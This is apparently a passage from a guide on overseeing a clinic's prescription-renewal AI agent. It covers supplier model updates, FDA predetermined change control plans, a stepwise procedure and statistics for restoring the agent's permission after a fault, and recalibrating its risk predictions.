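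A supplier might also change the model without changing the version name. Condition 7 would then stay true, and the weekly rerun of old requests might be the only way to detect the change. If the rerun's results change and nobody can explain why, the clinic should treat the agent as a new version.

Frequent updates could keep the agent from ever acting alone. The clinic needs more than two months to collect 960 clean cases, so if updates came every two months, it would never finish before the next one. The clinic can ask for a contract that gives it notice of changes and lets it keep a fixed version for, say, a year. It can then run the new version silently while the old one keeps working.

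Running both versions on the same requests also saves clinicians' time. Suppose the two versions draft different orders for 30 of 960 requests, and clinicians who check those 30 find no serious error by the new version. Then the update has probably added serious errors in fewer than 0.31% of cases. But the new version may also share the old one's errors, which could affect another 0.31% of cases and bring the total to 0.62%, twice the clinic's limit. To bring that possible total down to 0.31%, the clinic would need about 1,920 cases in each of the old record and the comparison, though clinicians would have to read only about 60 of the comparison cases.

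### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer can send the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The August 2025 document updates guidance first issued in December 2024. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, reports that the December guidance had gained a section on tracking versions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when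 a change still needs a new application.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Of those plans, 83% described how the manufacturer would develop and test the changes, and 72% included an impact assessment.

The same approach suits some of the clinic's repairs. Before the agent starts work, the clinic could approve any intercept shift of up to 0.7, up or down, and specify which cases to use for estimating the shift and which for testing it. For the test, it could adopt a rule from *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process* (Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh, 2024). Under this rule, a new version must improve on at least one measure and must not get worse on any other by more than a set margin, such as 0.01 on the c-statistic. Fixing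 the margin in advance stops people from relaxing it when they are eager to have the agent back.

The approach suits a new language model less well, because the clinic can't describe the change in advance as a manufacturer can, and a supplier's update may affect everything the agent does. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if a model updates continually, researchers should validate the updating system rather than each version. The clinic can't do this for a supplier whose methods it can't see. Its plan can specify the tests that a new model must pass, but the clinic must run them before it approves the model.

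### Restoring the agent's permission

Suppose the laboratory changes the layout of its reports, and the agent starts to mistake some old kidney results for new ones. Clinicians find six serious errors in 300 renewals. The clinic limits the agent to proposals and rewrites the tool that reads the reports. It could then restore the agent's permission as follows:

1. Record the exact version of the model, instructions and tools, and make no more changes.
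2. Run the repaired agent on the 300 renewals and on a set of older requests. If it fails, go back to the repair. If it passes, go on to step 3, but don't count any of these cases towards restoration.
3. Have clinicians approve every draft for requests that arrive after step 1, until 960 have gone by without a serious error.
4. Have someone who didn't make the repair check the record and sign for the new permission, which can't exceed the ceiling.
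5. Let the agent act with review afterwards for a set number of cases, then alone. Update the applicability statement with the new versions and dates.

The 300 renewals can't be used to test the repair because the clinic used them to design it. Suppose the new tool only recognises the six reports that caused the errors, and the agent still gets 2% of other cases wrong. It would get all 300 right on a second run, which would suggest an error rate of at most 1%. On 300 new requests, it would have only a 0.2% chance of making no errors.

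Clinical models have the same problem. A refitted logistic regression always has a calibration slope of 1 on the patients used to refit it. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the prostate model on only 100 patients and corrected for this, the slope was 0.76.

The bias can arise even if nobody looks at individual errors. Suppose the clinic tried 20 wordings of the agent's instructions on the same 100 requests, and each wording had a true error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, at least one wording would almost certainly make no errors on those requests. *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance* (2025) explains that a sound validation has to account for every choice that used the outcomes. Testing the chosen wording on new requests does this.

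The clinic should also decide beforehand what happens if a serious error occurs during step 3. Extending the test to about 1,520 cases after a single error would give a bad agent a second chance to pass, even though one error in that many cases is as good evidence as none in 960. For an agent exactly at the 0.31% limit, the chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.5%. The clinic can allow for this by requiring more cases from the start.

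Even 960 clean cases may be weak evidence that the original fault is fixed. If only 5% of requests involve the new report layout, the 960 will include about 48 of them, and an error rate of up to 6% would still be plausible for that group. The clinic could restore permission for all other requests and keep requiring approval of drafts that involve the new layout until it has tested enough of them.

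The clinic can make some repairs without waiting for new evidence. If the odds of harm have doubled, it can immediately add 0.69 to the log-odds of every prediction. With a threshold of 5%, the agent will then escalate every patient whose original prediction was above about 2.6%. If the estimate is wrong, the main downside is extra work for clinicians. If the odds of harm have halved, subtracting 0.69 would let the agent act for patients with original predictions of up to 9.5%. The agent has never acted alone for patients with original predictions above 5%, so clinicians should keep approving their renewals until it has enough clean cases from that group.
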